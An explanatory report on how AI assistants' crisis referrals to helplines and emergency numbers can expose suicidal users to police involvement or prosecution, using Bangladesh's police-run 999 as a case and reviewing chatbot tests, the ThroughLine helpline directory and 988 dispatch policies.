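# When an AI assistant's safety referral can expose a user to prosecution

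## What a safety referral is and how it can create legal risk

A safety referral is when an AI assistant directs a user in danger to a helpline, an emergency number, a doctor or the police. Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT make referrals when users write about suicide, and give similar advice when users write about overdoses, pregnancies or sexual assault. In some countries, the act the user describes is a crime, or the service that answers is legally required to report it to the authorities. A user who calls for medical help can then end up with a police file as well.

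Bangladesh shows how a safety referral can create legal risk. Suppose that a student in Dhaka tells an assistant that she swallowed a packet of sleeping pills an hour ago and is now frightened. The assistant urges her to call 999, the national emergency number. This is good advice that may save her life, but it also directs her to the police. Hossain's *Unnecessary, fake calls to emergency helpline 999 hindering genuine service* (2026) reported that 999 operates from the Police Control Room in Dhaka under a senior police officer. Of the roughly 2.7 million genuine emergency requests it had received by April 2026, 84% were for the police and 8% for an ambulance. The call-takers named in BSS's *999 emergency services saving lives, from locked rooms to highway crashes* (2025) are police constables. Attempted suicide is an offence under section 309 of the Penal Code, punishable by up to one year's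 simple imprisonment, a fine, or both, according to *More than 15,000 suicides reported each year*, Prothom Alo's report on a suicide prevention meeting in Dhaka.

She has few alternatives. *Suicide Prevention and the Sustainable Development Goals* (Khan, Arafat and Arendse, 2026) reports one dedicated crisis helpline in the country, Kaan Pete Roi, which is open twelve hours a day. A helpline also cannot treat poisoning. In the United Kingdom, the same number, 999, reaches an agent of the telephone company BT, according to the government's page *999 and 112*. The agent asks which service the caller needs and transfers the call, so a caller can ask for an ambulance before speaking to any police officer.

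### Who decides what happens next

The rest of this report uses four terms. A disclosure is a user's statement to an assistant about their own condition or conduct, such as the student's message about the pills. A referral is any step that directs a user to outside help, from naming a helpline to connecting a call. A notification is a message about a user that the company sends to a third party, such as a parent, a chosen contact or the police. Mandatory reporting is a professional's or citizen's legal duty to tell the authorities certain facts.

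The user can ignore a referral. ChatGPT recommended 988, the American suicide and crisis line, to Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died by suicide in February 2025. It is unclear whether she ever contacted it, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Suicide prevention specialists see this as a weakness of referrals, because a person in crisis can easily scroll past a phone number. Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, said in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* that the company was exploring a button that would let people call without switching to the phone app. The user would still decide whether to use it.

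With a notification, the company decides whether to alert someone else about the user. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature, which OpenAI launched in May 2026, alerts a person the user has named in advance if the system detects a serious safety risk. The feature is optional, and no alert goes out unless the user has named a contact (NPR, *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis*, 2026). The user therefore consents in the settings menu, perhaps months before the crisis, and the system determines when the alert is sent. Alerts to the parents of teenagers are another kind of notification, but they have been unreliable so far. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reported on cases in which the alert never came. Some companies also notify the police.

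Following a safety referral is voluntary, but it can lead to a report that the user cannot stop, because mandatory reporting usually applies after the user has accepted the referral. Before 2023, for example, hospitals in Pakistan had to tell the police about every admission after a suicide attempt, according to *From despair to hope*, a paper on suicide in the province of Balochistan.

### From the disclosure to the act of the state

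Between the student's message and a criminal charge lie several steps, and the chain can break at any of them.

The legal risk starts with what the user discloses. The Bangladeshi offence, as Khan and colleagues quote it, requires that a person attempt suicide and do "any act towards the commission of such offense". On that wording, a user who describes only suicidal thoughts has not admitted to a crime, but the student has described a completed act.

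Next the assistant has to guess where she is. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a sample reply, written for a user with delusions, that offers the number 988 "if you're in the U.S." and assures the user, "You're not in trouble." Both statements depend on the country, but only the offer of 988 is qualified accordingly. If the assistant told the student in Dhaka "You're not in trouble," it would be giving a legal assurance without grounds.

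The assistant then chooses a service based on its guess about the user's location. Better localisation, meaning a closer match between the resources shown and the user's country, can raise the legal risk. If the assistant correctly locates the student, it refers her to the police, whereas wrongly placing her in Ohio only gets her a useless number. This doesn't justify poor localisation, but a correct local number isn't necessarily safe to call.

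When she calls, the service makes a record. The Business Standard's *999 prevented around 1,500 suicide attempts* describes a call in which a constable wrote down the address of a man who had announced his suicide and immediately passed it to the local police station. A hospital also keeps notes. *The crime of surviving* (Mashhood and Khan, 2026) reports that public emergency departments in Pakistan produce paperwork that goes to the police, while richer families can often buy privacy at a private hospital. The conversation with the assistant is also a record, and a court may be able to order the company to hand it over.

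The last step is the state's response, which need not be a trial. Officers may question the patient, open a case, lay a charge or take no action. In some countries they take the survivor's fingerprints and create a criminal record, which can make it hard to get government documents and then a job, as the World Health Organization (WHO) noted in a 2023 policy brief.

Legal harm can reach the user along this chain by four routes:

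- The service prosecutes, or belongs to the body that does: a caller to Bangladesh's 999 is speaking to the police force that enforces section 309.
- The service must report: a hospital treats the patient and then, because the law requires it, informs the police.
- Police arrive with the help: the caller wants an ambulance or a counsellor, and officers come to the door as well.
- The record later becomes evidence: a call log, a hospital note or a chat transcript, made for the sake of care or convenience, ends up in a case file.

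The routes can overlap, and in Dhaka the first and third nearly always would. Some are also easier to foresee than others. Who runs an emergency number is public information, so an AI company can look it up once and store it. Whether officers will accompany an ambulance may depend on a dispatcher's decision during the call, which no database can include in advance.

### Laws on the books and laws in force

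The student probably would not go to prison. According to the WHO brief, suicide and suicide attempts are illegal in at least 23 countries, but attempts are punishable in only some of them. Section 309 appears to be mostly unenforced. An older legal commentary in the Bangladeshi newspaper Daily Observer asked whether readers knew of a single trial for the offence, and concluded that the section is not applied in practice. That is one commentator's impression rather than a count of cases, and nothing prevents the police from using the section.

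The law can still deter people from seeking help even when convictions are rare, because people act on what they think might happen to them, and most have never seen conviction figures. Patients in Bangladesh frequently leave hospital before their treatment is complete to avoid legal proceedings, according to the research news service 360info. *Suicide in Bangladesh*, an analysis of the wider causes of suicide there, reports that families conceal what happened, partly for fear of police harassment. *Suicide and Its Legal Implications in Pakistan*, a literature review, describes a similar pattern under Pakistan's old law. Prosecution was rare, but people expected harassment and embarrassment at the official medico-legal centres, so they took the injured to private hospitals that did not inform the authorities. These families mostly feared an encounter with the police, which can happen without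 a prosecution.

The International Association for Suicide Prevention's *Policy Position on the Decriminalisation of Attempted Suicide* (2026) also concludes from survivors' accounts that fear of arrest and a criminal record affects whether anyone calls an ambulance and whether the patient describes the injury honestly to a doctor. Mashhood and Khan suggest that the law may cause harm simply by being available, because the possibility of police involvement is enough to make people conceal an attempt and delay seeking help. They were writing a few months after Pakistan's Federal Shariat Court ordered the offence restored in May 2026, and they present this harm as likely but not yet measured.

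Much of the evidence is testimony and expert judgment, and none of these sources measures how many people avoided seeking help because of the law. Shame and religion also deter people from seeking help, and *Suicide in Bangladesh* lists them together with the police. *Patient experiences and contextual appropriateness of universal screening for depression* reports that when researchers asked patients in HIV care in Tanzania about that country's law against suicidal behaviour, 17 criticised it, and seven said that it worsened stigma and hindered people from seeking help. Three supported it because they thought fear would prevent attempts. IASP says that testimony is scarce because people at risk of prosecution cannot safely give it.

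Some defenders of these laws rely on the same fear. At the meeting that Prothom Alo covered, a senior police officer, Md Ashraful Islam, argued that section 309 deters attempts. He said government employees have lower suicide rates partly because they know an attempt could put them in prison for a year and end their careers, but he offered no figures. If he is right that people act on a penalty courts hardly ever impose, then a government employee who has already made an attempt has the same strong reason to tell nobody. Mashhood and Khan point out that some Pakistanis may learn of the offence only when they reach a hospital, which is too late for the law to deter the attempt but not too late for it to deter them from speaking openly about it.

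Users who know the law may never call the number the assistant gives them, while those who don't may call and learn of the legal risk only when a police officer answers.

### How many users, and what silence would cost

The best public figure for how often users disclose suicidal plans comes from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Platformer applied that share to the 800 million weekly users of the time and got 1.2 million people. In August 2026 NPR applied it to a newer figure of 900 million users, which gives 1.35 million. The increase reflects growth in ChatGPT's user base, not a new measurement of distress.

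OpenAI warned that the estimate could change materially. Because such conversations are rare, a system that catches a useful share of them will also flag some harmless ones, just as a good test for a very rare disease can flag more healthy people than sick ones. The estimate is also global, with no breakdown by country, so we don't know how many of these users live under a law like section 309. Many of them will have described a plan or an intention rather than an attempt, which is not an offence under the Bangladeshi wording. The 1.35 million therefore indicates how often an assistant may have to decide about a referral, and some unknown fraction of those users are at legal risk.

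Not making a referral can also be dangerous. The man whose address the constable wrote down was a 45-year-old accountant who had announced his suicide on Facebook and swallowed 32 sleeping pills. A colleague dialled 999. Police got into his locked house with his driver's help and took him to have his stomach pumped. The call probably saved his life, even though the police who answered it work in a country where attempted suicide is punishable. The Business Standard reports that between 2017 and January 2022 the service stopped 1,492 suicide attempts, while in at least 1,135 other cases the person died before police could arrive. These are the service's own counts, and some of the 1,492 might have lived without it.

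The student who has swallowed pills is in much the same position. Her medical danger is immediate and prison is a remote prospect, so an assistant would be badly wrong to withhold the 999 number to protect her from section 309. The case is different if she is describing an attempt from last year, from which she has physically recovered. She may still need someone to talk to, but an ambulance crew can no longer help her, and by calling 999 she would mainly be telling a constable that she has committed an offence.

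## How an assistant picks a helpline, and which countries have one

Bangladesh has one crisis line, Kaan Pete Roi. To refer the student who describes last year's attempt, an assistant has to recognise that she is in distress, work out which country she is in and find a current number for a service that is open when she calls. If any step fails, she may get an American hotline, the police or no number at all.

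### Two systems that can each supply a number

ChatGPT's language model may write a helpline number into its reply, and a separate detection system can also display one in a ready-made message, with wording such as "Help is available", according to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*. The user's own words can trigger that message, but so can a web page opened in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, so a person may see it without having disclosed anything. For these messages, OpenAI uses ThroughLine, a company that maintains a directory of helplines, and chooses resources based on the user's location.

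An app's written reply and its pop-up box can direct a user to resources in different countries. In *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers*, Hart described a test he ran from London for The Verge in late 2025. The products included Ash, which its maker promotes as an AI designed for mental health. Ash's written reply gave him 988, the American line, while a pop-up box in the same app offered resources for the correct country. Someone in crisis might dial the first number without working out which resource to use, as a calm reader could.

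Assistants sometimes refer users who show no sign of needing help and fail to refer users who do. In *Please Reach Out*, Benson, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) sent eight language models short statements about symptoms of depression and anxiety. All eight recommended professional help in reply to "My energy levels have not changed much," which discloses no symptom. But when the researchers first told the models to play a fictional character, referrals dropped by more than half for most models. Referrals also dropped for the most severe statements.

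A model can also identify a user's distress without referring them to a helpline or other resource. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported on research with that result. *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) reported that in DistressBench, a test by the company Scale AI, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correctly identified the distress but gave no referral in 35% of test conversations. The 35% is a share of conversations, not of chatbots as the headline says. The problem was worst in conversations that ran over several turns, where the models tended to offer sympathy instead.

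### Working out where the user is

Choosing a local helpline depends on evidence of the user's location, which is often ambiguous. OpenAI's help page mentions only "your location" and doesn't specify which data the company uses. A product could use any of the following.

| Evidence | What it indicates | Whom it can misplace |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Where the connection joins the internet | People using a VPN, which routes traffic through another country; some travellers with roaming phones |
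| Account or billing country | Where the user signed up or pays | Travellers, students abroad, migrants |
| Language | A group of possible countries | Speakers of Bengali, Arabic, Spanish, English and other shared languages |
| The user's own words | Any place the user mentions | People who mention home while abroad, or mention no place |

The network address is probably the most useful of these, but a VPN can make it show the wrong country. When Hart used a VPN, ChatGPT and Gemini gave appropriate numbers for whichever country he had set. If the student in Dhaka used a VPN with a Dutch server to keep her reading private, she would get Dutch helplines. People who fear the police have more reason than most to hide their location, so the users at greatest legal risk may also be the ones whose network address most often shows the wrong country.

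Migrants pose a different problem, because accurate evidence about them can point to two countries. For a Bangladeshi worker in Dubai who writes in Bengali, an ambulance would have to come from within the United Arab Emirates. But a counsellor who speaks Bengali may be easier to find in Dhaka, if the Bangladeshi line accepts calls from abroad, so the assistant may need to consider helplines in both countries.

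At least two assistants had the right location but didn't use it to choose a helpline. Hart found that the chatbots from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could all correctly state his location when he asked. Yet Anthropic's Claude had given him American crisis lines, and Meta AI had given him resources for Florida, which Meta called a technical glitch and fixed.

Knowing a user's country can be too little to go on, because laws can vary within it. Abortion law in the United States differs from state to state, but a query to ThroughLine's database requires only a country code and has no parameter for a state, according to */v2/helplines*, the company's reference page for software developers. The same query for help with pregnancy or abortion would therefore return the same list for a user in Texas and a user in California. ThroughLine's public website, Find A Helpline, does collect each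 visitor's city-level location and anonymises it before storage, according to the site's *Privacy Policy*. An AI company that wanted to account for state law would need similar data, and if it kept that data, it would have another record of where a person in distress had been.

Asking users where they are avoids much of this guesswork. Experts told Hart that the chatbots should have asked for his location before giving a number, because people in acute distress may give up when the first number is no use. Some did ask, but only alongside the American numbers. Once he told them he was in the UK, they responded appropriately.

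### Numbers from the model's memory

If the product has no directory, the model has to produce a number from its training data or search the web for one. Training data goes out of date. In a 2025 study led by Ryan McBain of RAND, a research organisation, ChatGPT consistently gave an older hotline number instead of 988, PsyPost reported. That may have done little harm, since the American lifeline's original number still works, but a small charity that changes its number may not be able to keep the old one running. Models can also give incorrect numbers. When Futurism tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, with messages from a person threatening suicide, it frequently gave incorrect hotline numbers.

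The most common fault in the tests is that chatbots give a number for another country. In August 2025, Wojciech Pichowicz and two colleagues at Wroclaw Medical University in Poland published a study of 29 chatbots. They sent each one a series of messages based on a standard scale for assessing suicide risk, starting with "I feel very depressed" and ending with a message from a user about to take a bottle of pills. Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) reported that 24 of the chatbots were made for mental health and five were general assistants, including ChatGPT and Gemini. The researchers rated 15 chatbots as marginal, 14 as inadequate and none as adequate. Of the 23 that suggested emergency care, 18 first gave a number for a different country.

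Most of those numbers were American, according to Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*. When the researchers then told the chatbots where the user was, only just over half gave the right emergency number. This is worse than Hart's result and suggests that some of the chatbots didn't have the correct number. But many were small mental health products, so the study is weak evidence about the large assistants that most people use.

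Hart's test covers more of those, but it used only one tester and one basic request. He told each chatbot that he was having thoughts of hurting himself and asked for the number of a crisis line. ChatGPT and Gemini gave accurate British resources at once. Claude, Character.AI and DeepSeek pointed him to American lines, though some added a few international numbers or offered to look up local ones. Grok refused to engage but mentioned the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which keeps a list of hotlines by country. Replika, a companion app, ignored the disclosure and chatted about its own name until he repeated the request. A single trial can't give a failure rate, and several companies told him they had changed their products or were about to.

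*Please Reach Out* is a much larger study of how models respond when they are not part of a product. Benson and colleagues wrote 840 prompts: 42 symptoms at four levels of severity, each phrased in five ways. They ran six models with publicly available weights, and reached OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 through developer interfaces. Another language model classified the replies, and its labels agreed closely with a human annotator's on a sample of 336.

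Four of the eight models rarely gave a helpline. On the prompts that implied suicidal thoughts, GPT-5-Mini always gave one, while three of the open models more often recommended a mental health professional. On average, the helpline number came about two thirds of the way through the reply. When Google's Gemma included a helpline, it came after an average of 885 words.

Nearly all the helplines were specific to America, England, Canada or Australia, the researchers note in a footnote that gives no count. The prompts didn't state a location, so a model could only guess or ask, and some did ask. The footnote is therefore not evidence that ChatGPT would give a user in Dhaka a Canadian number. The skew towards these countries matters more for the many smaller apps built on such models, because users get whatever number the model learned in training unless the developer adds a location and a directory.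 Two of the therapy apps that Hart tried, Earkick and Therachat, gave him only American numbers. Earkick's co-founder said the web version would have defaulted to American contacts when it had no location.

Other large evaluations measure crisis replies more broadly. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) sent 2,046 real-world messages from public datasets to five models, three times each, and had another model rate every reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek-V3.2 rarely gave harmful replies, while GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast did so more often. All five relied heavily on stock responses that often didn't fit the user's situation. Because each reply got a single overall rating, the ratings can't show how often a phone number was right for the user's country.

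The most recent large test, *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), collected 960 conversations of 20 turns each through public chatbot interfaces. A language model played six suicidal characters from Singapore, ranging from a teenager to an elderly widow, whose speech reflected the country's mix of languages. Crisis-referral coverage was 82.9% for the general assistants (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3) and 5.4% for the companion apps (Character.AI and Replika). In one example a general assistant gave local crisis resources, but the percentages measure how often referrals appeared, not how often they led to a service in Singapore.

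OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer generations of models since all of these tests, including those that Liao and colleagues tested between May and July 2026, so the rankings of individual models are out of date. The American default may last longer, at least in products that rely on the model's memory, because even a more capable model lacks the user's location unless the product or the user provides it.

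None of these tests covers a country that punishes attempted suicide, and repeating them on newer models wouldn't change that. Hart was in London, the Pichowicz team works in Poland, and Liao's characters live in Singapore. To find out what the student in Dhaka would see, a tester would have to run the same prompts from Bangladesh, in Bengali, and record whether the assistant named Kaan Pete Roi, 999 or an American line.

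### What the ThroughLine directory checks

With a directory, an assistant can use a list that people maintain instead of relying on the model's memory. ThroughLine defines a helpline as a free, confidential service that connects people in crisis with a human being without an appointment. It scores each candidate on a nine-point system meant to confirm that the service is legitimate and active, and lists only those that pass at least stage seven. Its public documentation doesn't show what the last two stages involve or which services fall short of them, but the company provides further details of the criteria on request.

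ThroughLine staff regularly collect information from the helplines themselves. They also test selected web addresses and phone numbers, and audit the data by country and topic. These checks should catch the outdated numbers that models reproduce from training data. Besides suicide, the topics listed include self-harm, substance use, sexual abuse, pregnancy and abortion, and gender and sexual identity. An assistant can therefore request a service that specialises in what the user disclosed, where one exists.

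Listed services must also meet the standards of care in Find Helpline's *Inclusive Care Policy*. They should not judge callers, for example for their gender or sexual orientation, and should respect their autonomy, which includes involving them in decisions. The rule against judging sexual orientation is valuable to a gay user in a hostile country, provided that someone tests whether the service follows it. ThroughLine says it asks partners to agree to the standards during verification, which is a weaker check than observing calls.

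### Whether the directory records police contact

ThroughLine's directory has no dedicated field for a service's policy on contacting the police. Its developer reference lists fields for name and website, topics, specialties, languages, interpretation, opening hours, ways to make contact and membership of outside organisations, but none for mandatory reporting or for sending police or an ambulance without the caller's consent. A policy could appear in the free-text description or under "specialties", but an assistant couldn't rely on that to filter out every line that calls the police.

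The omission matters because helplines differ in when they call emergency services, and lines with different policies could look the same in the directory's structured data. Trans Lifeline's *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?* explains that its operators call emergency services for a caller in danger only if the caller asks. It describes calling without the caller's request as very common on American suicide hotlines.

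ThroughLine addresses the worry in general terms. Find Helpline's *What to expect when contacting a helpline* says that helplines won't call the police about suicidal thoughts unless they believe the caller is about to act on a plan and can't work with them on staying safe. It adds that callers can ask about a line's policy before sharing anything. This advice is useful, but one general description can't be accurate for every service in more than a hundred countries, and it doesn't cover the caller's legal position if the police do come. OpenAI similarly tells users to check the crisis line's terms for exceptions to confidentiality. Both companies leave the research to a person in distress, although ThroughLine's staff already contact the helplines to verify their details and could also ask for each one's policy and record it.

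Emergency numbers have a similar problem. The ThroughLine record can hold one emergency number for each country, but it has no label for who answers. Bangladesh and the United Kingdom would both be listed with "999", and an assistant couldn't tell from the record that the Bangladeshi number reaches the police.

### Countries with no helpline, or one that is hard to reach

A directory can't supply a helpline in a country that has none, and the number of such countries is uncertain. ThroughLine's developer documentation refers to services in over 130 countries. Its *Support for your users' hardest moments* lists more than 1,500 services in over 170 countries, and its *For Trust & Safety Teams* gives 178 countries. ThroughLine doesn't date these figures, so the differences may reflect growth or different ways of counting territories and services.

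The United Nations has 193 member states. If the directory were complete and listed only member states, the lowest coverage figure would leave about 60 of them without a helpline and the highest about 15. The number without a dedicated suicide helpline could be higher, because the directory covers 23 topics and a country could be listed for a single domestic violence or gambling line. Befrienders Worldwide, a network of crisis helplines, is active in 48 countries, according to the resource list at the end of Hart's article, but many national lines don't belong to it.

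ThroughLine gives three common reasons why a country has no helpline. Small countries may lack the resources, and only a quarter of those with fewer than a million people have one. Poorer countries often lack the funding and trained staff. The third reason is cultural and legal. Religion and custom can make a helpline unacceptable, and ThroughLine refers to "legal restrictions on suicide in up to 52 countries." The WHO counts at least 23 countries where suicide or attempted suicide is illegal, but ThroughLine doesn't define "restrictions", so the two figures may count different things.

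If the law does discourage helplines, the countries where calling the police is most dangerous are also more likely to have no helpline. An assistant there may have no local number to give except the emergency one. It could also suggest a foreign line that accepts international calls, or help the user think of a doctor or relative to turn to, but it couldn't present any of these as a local crisis service. ThroughLine gives no country-by-country data for this explanation, so the strength of the link is unknown. A country can have both a criminal law and a helpline, as Bangladesh does.

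Even where a helpline exists, it may be closed when the user needs it. OpenAI tells users that crisis lines typically operate around the clock, but Kaan Pete Roi is open for only twelve hours a day. If an assistant gives the student only that number during the other twelve, nobody will answer the call. The directory stores opening hours and time zones, so a product can check whether a line is open before showing it and, if it is closed, tell the user when it next opens.

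A national line may also work only in the main official language, which is little use to migrants or people from linguistic minorities who can't describe a crisis in it. The ThroughLine record lists the languages each service supports and whether it provides interpretation. But the only required query parameter is the country, and there is no parameter for language, so the developer has to check the languages in the results. Otherwise, an assistant may answer in fluent Bengali and then give the number of a line that works only in English.

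ThroughLine lists only services that are free to use, so cost should be a smaller barrier. Standard phone charges may still apply, though, and a caller with no credit on a prepaid phone may not be able to call a line that isn't toll-free. Text and online chat can be cheaper and are easier to use in a crowded home where relatives might overhear a call. But they need a working data connection and can leave messages on the phone that someone else may read.

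## What crisis lines and emergency services do with a call

A free and confidential helpline may still send police to a caller's home. Crisis services often use the term "active rescue" for sending police or an ambulance to a caller who has not agreed to it. The 988 Lifeline in the United States requires active rescue in some cases. Trans Lifeline refuses to do it for a caller in danger, and Samaritans, which serves the UK and Ireland, does it in fewer circumstances than 988.

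### What the service can see

A 988 counsellor sees a caller's phone number or a web chat user's IP address (network address), but doesn't otherwise know who or where the person is, according to the *988 Frequently Asked Questions* from SAMHSA, the US government agency that oversees the line.

The 988 phone network needs a caller's rough location because it consists of more than 200 independent local centres. GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), an audit for the US Congress, reports that 988 has generally routed calls by the caller's approximate location since September 2024. Before that it used the phone number, so someone calling from Virginia with a Texas number reached a centre in Texas. It still routes texts by area code, and it routes chats by the postal code the user types in. The centre doesn't receive the caller's exact position.

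To find a caller precisely, the centre has to involve 911, the American emergency number. *The Problem With 988* (Leigh, Latty and colleagues, 2024), a critical report that Trans Lifeline helped to fund, describes the steps. The counsellor alerts a supervisor, who gives the 911 operator the phone number or IP address and anything the caller has mentioned about home or work. For a mobile phone, the operator asks the phone company for the phone's location, and in most states the police must approve the request. The company can switch on the phone's location sensors even if the owner has turned them off, and federal rules require it to locate the phone to within 50 metres. This can take 15 minutes or several hours. 988 is therefore accurate when it tells callers that it doesn't know where they are, but 911 can often find them from a phone number alone.

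Samaritans hides a caller's number from the volunteer who answers, but its central system stores it. According to Samaritans' *Privacy Statement*, staff can unmask the number through a documented process, for example when British or Irish police ask for information. Calls to the line don't appear on the caller's phone bill. Samaritans doesn't record call audio, and it deletes emails and chats 30 days after the last contact.

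American crisis lines can keep more. 988 Lifeline tells its users that its centres must hold contact records for at least three years and that, in some states, they use personal information to bill insurers. It also warns callers in its greeting that staff may monitor or record calls. Crisis Text Line keeps every message sent or received. Any of these records could interest an investigator long after the crisis.

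Some lines can act only on what the caller tells them. Every service studied in *Assessing and Responding to Suicide Risk in Children and Young People*, a study of helpline staff, needed basic details such as a name and location before it could send help. Two wrote down personal details that came up in conversation, without the caller's explicit consent, in case they needed them later.

### How a counsellor decides that a caller is in danger

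988 Lifeline's *Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to ask about suicide in every conversation. If the caller has had suicidal thoughts in the past few days, the counsellor assesses their desire to die, their intent to act, their capability to do it, and anything in their life that might hold them back. If the caller has done anything to harm themselves that day, the counsellor must find out whether a suicide attempt is in progress.

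When the counsellor concludes that the caller is at imminent risk, the policy requires the least invasive step that will keep the caller safe. This could be a safety plan, a relative who comes over, or a mobile crisis team, ideally made up of mental health workers rather than police. As a last resort, the counsellor must request emergency dispatch without consent if the caller still can't or won't act to stay safe, or if an attempt is already under way. The centre then has to check that responders reached the caller. If it can't confirm this, it may ask police or a mobile team for a welfare check, a visit to see whether the caller is safe.

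By this test, the student in Dhaka who has just swallowed pills would get an ambulance whether or not she agreed. If she were describing an attempt from last year, that attempt would count towards her capability but wouldn't by itself put her at imminent risk.

Leigh and colleagues object that such assessments don't work, citing a review of 50 years of research in which professionals predicted suicide no better than chance. But predicting who will eventually die by suicide is harder than recognising that a caller has just taken an overdose. The finding is therefore a stronger argument against sending emergency services to callers who have only described a plan than to callers who have already overdosed.

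### How often 988 sends help without consent

According to 988 Lifeline, emergency services become involved in less than 2% of calls, and over half of those dispatches have the caller's consent. The first figure is based on about 3.1 million calls between 2019 and 2023, from the centres that reported such data. The counts behind it appear in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024), a white paper from Vibrant Emotional Health, the non-profit that runs the network.

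Drapeau's figures add up to 58,216 dispatches, or 1.9% of calls. Callers consented to 26,904 of these and did not consent to 23,683. In the other 7,629 cases, responders couldn't find the person, and the records don't show whether there was consent. The claim that "over half" consented is correct only if those cases are excluded. Including them lowers the share with recorded consent to 46%.

In Drapeau's data, about one call in 130 led to a recorded dispatch without consent. According to GAO's figures, 988 answered roughly 11 million calls from its launch in July 2022 to September 2025. At the same rate, more than 80,000 of those calls would have led to such a dispatch. This is only a projection, because most of Drapeau's data predates the launch and the number of local centres reporting fell from 92 to 20.

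The 2% figure may be misleadingly low for someone whom an assistant has referred because of a suicide plan, since it covers all calls, including those about loneliness or a bad day. Among calls that the local centres classed as imminent risk, 25% ended in dispatch without consent.

The risk also depends on which centre answers the call. Drapeau cites a 2007 sample from four centres in which one sent emergency services on 0.5% of calls and another on 8.5%.

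Leigh and colleagues think 2% is far too low. They point to a 2022 survey of state crisis lines in which centres sent police on an average of 3.6% of calls, and on 17.3% in the highest state. But that survey included lines outside 988 and averaged across states rather than calls, and the median state's rate was 2.0%. Their complaint about secrecy is stronger. In July 2022 they first asked SAMHSA for data on dispatches and outcomes, and the agency's reply two years later included nothing about emergency interventions.

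### Lines with other rules

Trans Lifeline contacts the authorities in only three situations: the caller asks for it, there is a credible threat to someone else, or the law on child abuse and neglect requires a report. A helpline can't waive mandatory reporting, however strongly it believes in consent, so a teenager who calls about suicidal thoughts and mentions violence at home could still set off a report.

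Every centre in the 988 network must accept the dispatch rule, so a line that rejects it, like Trans Lifeline, can't join or receive 988 funding. Another line, Samaritans NYC, uses no caller ID and promises not to send police or an ambulance without consent. Some frightened users would prefer lines like these, but an assistant that treats 988 as the only American helpline will never mention them.

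Samaritans in the UK and Ireland lists eight exceptions to confidentiality. It calls an ambulance when a caller seems unable to make rational decisions, and it passes on information when a court order or national law requires it. It also breaks confidentiality over terrorism, threats to other people, and harm to a child or an adult at risk. Under these rules, Samaritans would not normally send an ambulance to an adult who is thinking clearly and refuses one, whereas a 988 counsellor who judged the same person to be at imminent risk would have to send help.

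When a caller under 18 is at imminent risk, Lines for Life, an American crisis line, may contact a parent instead of an ambulance. For a gay teenager whose parents don't know about their sexuality, contacting a parent could be more dangerous than calling an ambulance.

### When the emergency number or the hospital leads to the police

These policies come from countries where police who answer a suicide call are not there to charge the caller with attempted suicide. Samaritans' privacy statement, for example, allows the charity to share a caller's details to report a suspected criminal offence. In the UK, that doesn't cover the caller's own suicide attempt, but the same wording would cover it in Bangladesh, where attempted suicide is a crime.

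The 988 rule would be riskier still, because a counsellor in Dhaka who followed it would have to alert the police by dialling 999.

A crisis line's promise that calls are "confidential" is therefore too vague to rely on in a country that punishes suicide attempts. Before an assistant refers anyone to Kaan Pete Roi, its developer should find out whether the line stores phone numbers, whether it ever calls 999 against a caller's wishes, and whether its staff believe the law obliges them to report an attempt.

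Even if a helpline never contacts the police, it can't stop a hospital from doing so when a caller needs treatment. In Pakistan, paperwork from public emergency departments goes to the police, so a caller who speaks to a counsellor and agrees to go to hospital could end up with a police file.

In the United States, too, a 911 call about a mental health crisis often brings police. *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises* lists arrests, injuries and shootings among the outcomes. Officers shot and killed 178 people between 2019 and 2021 after calls for help with a mental health crisis, according to a Washington Post count that Vice reported. In *Why to not call the police on trans people in crisis*, Trans Lifeline tells readers that police will almost certainly come if they dial 911, but it gives no figures.

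The legal danger for an American caller comes mostly from what else officers learn once they arrive. At a federal forum on 988 in May 2022, a panel that included mental health professionals and survivors of suicide attempts warned that, after a forced intervention, callers could face prosecution or family separation under laws on abortion, immigration and transgender people.

Some American therapists avoid directing clients to 911. One of the queer therapists interviewed for *I'm Going to Do Everything I Can* never recommends calling it, and sends clients to a mobile crisis team or an emergency room instead. This advice is sensible only where hospitals treat a suicide attempt as a medical matter.

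### The case for sending help anyway

In *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of intervention...* (2024), 988 gives its reasons for intervening. Suicidal people are usually ambivalent about dying, and someone who calls a suicide prevention line probably has some wish to live. Acute distress can also narrow a person's thinking until death looks like the only way out, and psychosis or drugs can further impair judgement. On this view, refusing help during a crisis may not reflect what the caller wants.

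The rule also came about because counsellors had done too little on some calls. Drapeau describes a 2007 study by Mishara and colleagues, who listened in on crisis lines and heard 33 suicide attempts in progress. Counsellors sent emergency services in only six of these cases and took no rescue action in ten. The network wrote its guidelines on imminent risk in response to the study.

A later study by Gould and colleagues, also in Drapeau's paper, suggests how many people a strict consent rule would affect. Counsellors at eight centres handled 99 calls with an attempt in progress. They persuaded 30% of the callers to accept emergency services and sent help to another 47% without their agreement. Some of that second group might have died without help, but the study can't show how many because withholding emergency services from a comparison group would be unethical.

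Trans Lifeline argues that sending police or an ambulance can make a later suicide more likely. A police visit may reveal to a family that their child is trans, and the family may then throw the child out. A poor caller can lose their home because of an ambulance bill. Callers who lose trust in the line may also never call again.

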